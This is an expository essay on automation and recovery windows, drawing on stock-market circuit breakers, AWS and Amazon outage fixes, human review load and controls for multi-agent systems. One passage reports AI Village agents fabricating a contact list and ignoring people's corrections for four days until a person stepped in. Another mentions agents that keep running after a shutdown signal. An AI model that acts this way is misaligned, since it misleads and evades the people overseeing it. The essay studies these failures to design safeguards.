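Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global industry survey that concluded that traditional manual oversight no longer suits AI, and that errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated. The survey collected the views of firms, vendors and regulators, and did not measure how long it took to find errors.

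### Whether anyone tracks recovery windows

None of these surveys or assessments reports a recovery window, but some organizations keep related numbers. Many software teams record their recovery time, which is how long they took to restore service after a failure. Grid operators have a time limit for restoring the balance between supply and demand. The closest equivalent is in Britain, where regulators require banks to set the longest disruption they could tolerate to each important service. Banks choose that limit beforehand for a whole service and don't measure it for a particular fault.

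Recovery time alone can be misleading. Suppose a company takes 20 minutes to correct a certain kind of error both before and after it adopts agents. If the harm used to become permanent after an hour and now becomes permanent after 15 minutes, the company can no longer correct the error in time.

New reporting rules could fill part of the gap. The FCA wants firms' incident reports to cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Near misses are especially useful because they show how much time was left when someone stopped the fault. To calculate a recovery window from these reports, the regulator would need to know when the fault began, when it was detected and contained, and when the firm believes it would have been too late to stop it.

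## Whether slack can be put back

Leveson and colleagues argue that engineers can usually choose how strongly the parts of a system depend on one another. If so, an organization that has lost slack through automation should be able to restore it by adding pauses, limits and barriers. Stock exchanges have been trying this since the 1980s with trading halts, which have the longest record of any such measure.

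### Market-wide trading halts

American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6 percent in one day. These rules stop all share trading when prices fall past a set threshold. They first halted trading on 27 October 1997, for half an hour, after the index fell 350 points, or 4.54 percent. When trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and triggered a second halt, which closed the market for the day.

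According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the consensus afterward was that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 10 percent, which was too high to stop the flash crash of 2010. Under the rules they adopted in 2012, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent.

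The 7 percent halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The working group found that price swings subsided after trading resumed, and that all S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes after each halt ended. It concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. But the group consisted of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so its members were judging their own rules. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates and announced emergency lending during those weeks, which makes the halts' effect hard to isolate.

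*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* studies this by comparing changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison group (a difference-in-differences design). Immediately after trading resumed from a halt, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The halts seem to have made trading more volatile at the restart while bringing in the buyers who were missing in the flash crash.

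Even this safeguard depended on people, because the Chicago futures exchange did not receive the stock markets' halt signal automatically. New York Stock Exchange staff opened a conference call whenever a halt looked likely, and staff in Chicago manually halted trading about a minute after each threshold was crossed. About 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

### Pauses for single securities

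The flash crash also led to trading pauses for individual securities. The SEC approved the first version in June 2010 and its replacement, limit up-limit down, in May 2012. The newer rule sets a band around a security's average price over the previous five minutes and prevents trades outside it. If trading hasn't resumed within the band after 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes.

The rule had a severe test on 24 August 2015. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the most actively traded fund that follows the S&P 500 fell more than 5 percent before the market opened. Trading then paused 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds whose own shares trade on an exchange), an average of more than three each.

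Arbitrageurs normally keep the price of such a fund close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning, other safeguards had delayed the opening of nearly half of those shares on the New York Stock Exchange, which made the funds hard to value. The repeated pauses may then have delayed the trades that would have corrected the funds' prices. ICI, the American fund industry's association, blames flaws in the trading rules rather than the design of the funds, though it has an interest in that answer. The rules can't explain everything, because a fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index also swung sharply even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time.

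The exchanges did find one flaw in the rule. If a security had no opening trade, the rule centered its first price band on the midpoint between the opening bid and offer. Suppose a share is worth $50, but the only orders are a bid at $20 and an offer at $60. A 10 percent band around the $40 midpoint runs from $36 to $44, so the share can't trade at $50. The exchanges changed the calculation in July 2016.

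These pauses can also slow a recovery. After the market-wide halts of March 2020, single-security pauses interrupted price rises more often than price falls. Fast price changes trigger a pause whether they are part of a panic or a return to normal.

### The magnet effect

A halt can also influence trading before it happens. Investors who fear they will soon be unable to sell may sell early, which pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose each 1 percent fall normally leads to sales that lower the price by another 0.8 percent. The loop gain is then 0.8, so the fall dies out. If fear of a halt causes extra sales that lower the price by a further 0.3 percent, the gain rises to 1.1 and the fall sustains itself until trading stops.

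The best-known example is China's market-wide circuit breaker. It stopped trading on 4 and 7 January 2016, and the authorities suspended it within days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. An American advisory committee later cited evidence that selling had intensified as the market's fall neared 7 percent, as people tried to trade before the breaker closed the market.

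Other research supports the effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which volatility rises drastically as the market approaches a halt, and reports that market data support the model's predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares that reached their maximum permitted price during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of that ceiling was six times as strong when the market index was within 3 percent of triggering a general halt. The sample was small, and the study concerns a ceiling on rising prices, so it isn't direct evidence of panic selling.

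The evidence from March 2020 mostly suggests otherwise. WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group points out that the index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March and then turned back. It also argues that the 7 percent threshold did not especially attract prices, because the index kept falling after the four halts, to lows between 8 and 12.2 percent. The second argument is weak because the 7 percent halt can occur only once a day, so after it has happened, nobody has a reason to rush to trade before it.

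Four halts are too few to settle whether there is a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt. Three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had fallen overnight, which left little time for such a rush. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observes that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, but that could happen in a rapidly falling market without any magnet effect.

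The studies would conflict less if the strength of the magnet effect depends on how much a halt harms traders. Someone who needs cash today can wait 15 minutes but can't wait until tomorrow. In 1997 the next threshold was close and would end the day's trading, whereas in March 2020 the closing threshold was 13 percentage points beyond the first. The working group draws no conclusion about a magnet effect near 20 percent, because the index has not fallen close enough to that threshold to provide data. Exchanges might also weaken the effect by changing the trigger. In the model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by volatility attracts the price less than one triggered at a particular price.

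Trading halts therefore partly support Leveson and colleagues. Exchanges did loosen the coupling of a very fast market, but they spent decades revising the halts, and some versions probably tightened the coupling.

### Limits and barriers in software

Engineers use measures similar to the trading halt. A rate limit caps how much work a system accepts in a given time. A staged release sends a change to a few machines before the rest. Isolation divides a service into separate cells, so a fault in one leaves the others running. Engineers can also limit how much equipment an automated system may remove at once.

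After the October 2025 outage, AWS announced changes that use two of these ideas. One would make an EC2 rate limit depend on the length of the queue. In the earlier example, a manager could set up 100 leases a minute, requests expired after ten minutes, and 3,000 requests at once left it stuck. If the manager rejected new requests whenever 900 were waiting, every request it accepted would succeed, and all 3,000 machines could have leases in half an hour.

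AWS also planned to cap the capacity that a load balancer can remove after failed health checks. Suppose 100 servers are each 60 percent busy and 50 healthy ones fail faulty checks. Without a cap, the other 50 would need to run at 120 percent of capacity. With a cap of 20 servers, the remaining 80 would be 75 percent busy. But if 50 servers really have failed, the cap leaves 30 of them in use, and they receive three-eighths of the requests.

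AWS had already switched off worldwide the automation that caused the first fault, and promised to fix it and add protection against incorrect plans before turning it back on. It was also building tests for the lease recovery that had failed. These measures closely match the causes AWS identified, but the fixes and tests were not yet in place when AWS announced them. AWS would have to learn whether they work from its tests or from the next comparable failure.

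Isolation would have addressed a different weakness: AWS's three Enactors all applied one plan for the whole region. AWS used a single plan because it made shared capacity easier to manage. If the region had been split into ten cells, each with its own plan and address record, deleting one record might have cut off only a tenth of the customers. But AWS would have had ten plans to manage and could not have shared spare machines as freely.

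Staged release adds slack only if the first stage lasts long enough for faults to appear. Suppose a company sends 1 percent of its traffic, or 100,000 requests an hour, to a new version with a fault that affects one request in a million. A one-hour trial would miss the fault about 90 percent of the time, and a 24-hour trial about 9 percent.

The method also requires running old and new versions side by side, which Knight Capital did by accident in 2012. It needs barriers between the stages, too. L3Harris was replacing the FAA's routers one site at a time, but problems still spread across the network.

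### Amazon's 90-day reset

Amazon's response to its March 2026 outages relied more on procedure. For 90 days, engineers had to get additional approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks before changing any of about 335 critical retail systems. Amazon called this "controlled friction" in internal documents, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Amazon could easily justify some delay, since it had reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in the 5 March outage alone.

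Amazon denies that junior and mid-level engineers need senior approval for every change made with AI. It makes more sense to base approval rules on how critical a system is, because a rule that covered only AI-written code would not have applied to the engineer who followed an AI tool's bad advice.

The number of outages after the reset would not show clearly whether it worked. Amazon introduced it after an unusually bad week, so some improvement was likely anyway. If serious outages normally happen at random about once a quarter, 37 percent of quarters would have none even if the reset had no effect. Amazon could have learned more by applying the rules to a random half of the 335 systems and comparing ordinary faults and delays in the two halves. The reset was also temporary, and engineers facing the same deadlines could stop taking the extra time as soon as it ended.

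### Human approval as a buffer

An approval step provides both a delay and a judgement. The delay can help even if the reviewer is careless, because someone else may notice the fault in the meantime. The judgement depends on the reviewer's attention, which doesn't grow with the number of requests. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer made about the same number of comments while the workload doubled.

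*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* synthesizes research from medicine, defence and other fields on why this happens. People who receive too many warnings start to ignore them. Fluent, confident output encourages people to approve it without checking. More explanation can make things worse, because an overloaded reviewer may respond by trusting the system. Because the paper is a synthesis, it gives reasons to expect weak review but doesn't measure how weak it is.

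*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the company slows the agents, pauses the less urgent ones or adds reviewers. This resembles AWS's queue-based limit, but applies to human reviewers. The framework also suggests sending only risky actions to people, which can catch more errors than reviewing everything.

Suppose, with invented figures, that agents make 300 changes a day. Sixty are high-risk, and 5 percent of those are faulty. The other 240 are low-risk, and 0.5 percent of those are faulty. That makes 4.2 faulty changes a day.

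| What people review | Share of faults they catch in what they review | Faults caught per day | Faults missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 changes, quickly | 20% | 0.84 | 3.36 |
| Only the 60 high-risk changes, carefully | 70% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The advantage depends on correct sorting, since no person will look at a dangerous change in the low-risk group.

Companies rarely know their catch rates, but they could measure them. The framework proposes inserting known errors into the stream of requests and comparing the share that reviewers catch under normal pressure with the share they catch when they have plenty of time. Fifty planted errors would give a rough figure. If reviewers caught 30, the true rate would probably be between 45 and 75 percent. Planted errors can't show how reviewers would handle a kind of fault that nobody has imagined, which is the kind that concerned Perrow.

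Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent. The framework describes a 2025 episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. One agent referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, and another created an empty file named as if it were the list. Four agents then spent four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. They stopped only when a person intervened. The episode also shows that using models from different companies doesn't reliably stop an error from spreading.

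### Agents that belong to different organizations

The organizers of the AI Village could remove an agent from their own platform, but a company can't do that to a supplier's agent. The framework therefore sorts systems of agents by who can act when something goes wrong. In the simplest case, one organization governs every agent. In the next, several organizations share a platform under agreed rules, as in an online marketplace. In the third, the open internet, no authority covers all the agents.

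A service designed for human customers becomes part of a larger system of agents as soon as a customer sends an agent to use it, and the company that runs the service may not notice.

Crossing a boundary between organizations removes several kinds of slack. Neither side can read the other's logs, so diagnosis takes longer. The two agents may mean different things by a word such as "deadline" and proceed without noticing. Above all, neither side can reverse a completed action alone. If a purchasing agent orders 10,000 parts when its company needs 1,000, the company has to persuade the supplier to cancel, and that negotiation is no faster than one between people.

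Some of the framework's remedies would help on both sides of such a boundary. Agents can exchange forms with required fields, so a missing value stops the process and prompts a question. In the framework's example, a travel agent that receives a request in ordinary prose guesses the departure airport and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. An empty required field for the airport would have made it ask. But the organizations would still have to agree on what "deadline" means.

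A halt also has to reach every agent. If one agent has started others, stopping the first may leave the rest running. The framework therefore recommends passing the shutdown signal down the chain and giving every agent a time limit in case the signal fails. The futures exchange that waited for a phone call had a similar problem, even though it had only a few institutions to coordinate.

Exchanges are the best precedent for a shared platform because they can halt trading for everyone at once and cancel trades afterwards. In March 2020 the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had arrived after the halts began. A marketplace for agents could make large orders binding only after an hour. That would lengthen the recovery window for every member, but the members would have to agree to it beforehand. Nobody can impose such a rule on the open internet, so a company's main protection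 there is to limit what its own agent can commit to.

There has been little opportunity to test these controls in practice. The framework's researchers consulted companies and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare, and that most agents dealing with outsiders had narrow, closely controlled tasks.

### What the delay costs

A delay that catches faults also slows repairs. Suppose a service has two outages a month and each lasts two hours. If an extra approval adds half an hour to every repair, it has to prevent at least a fifth of the outages just to keep total downtime the same. Companies can exempt emergencies, but the exemption becomes a way around the check. As the PocketOS deletion showed, any credential that bypasses approval has to be out of agents' reach.

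Halts can also stop people from leaving a market when they need to. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and also had some of the largest losses. Countries with unstable markets may be more likely to adopt strict rules, so this comparison is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to expect halts to prevent a long decline.

If one seller's agent waits ten minutes for approval and a rival's answers at once, the rival may win the customer even if its agent makes more mistakes. Amazon could slow all 335 systems because it owned them. Competitors can sustain a pause much more easily if it applies to all of them, and a shared pause also does less damage, as the flash crash showed.

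### Which remedies have been shown to work

The remedies differ greatly in how much anyone knows about their results.

| Remedy | Evidence about outcomes |
|---|---|
| Market-wide trading halts | Several real halts, with good results in 2020 and bad ones in 1997 and 2016 |
| Pauses for single securities | Many real pauses, including a day on which they may have delayed recovery |
| Checks on messages between agents | Experiments with small teams, in which Xie and colleagues' safeguard stopped most planted errors |
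| Human approval | Measurements of reviewers' workload and comments, but few of the errors they catch |
| AWS's limits and Amazon's reset | A rationale based on particular outages |
| Controls across organizations | Mostly a rationale, with few deployments to study |

Organizations can improve on this before a disaster happens. American exchanges rehearse their market-wide halts four times a year. While preparing a 2019 test of what would happen after a full-day closure, they discovered that they had different plans for reopening the next morning. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020 and have not yet needed it.
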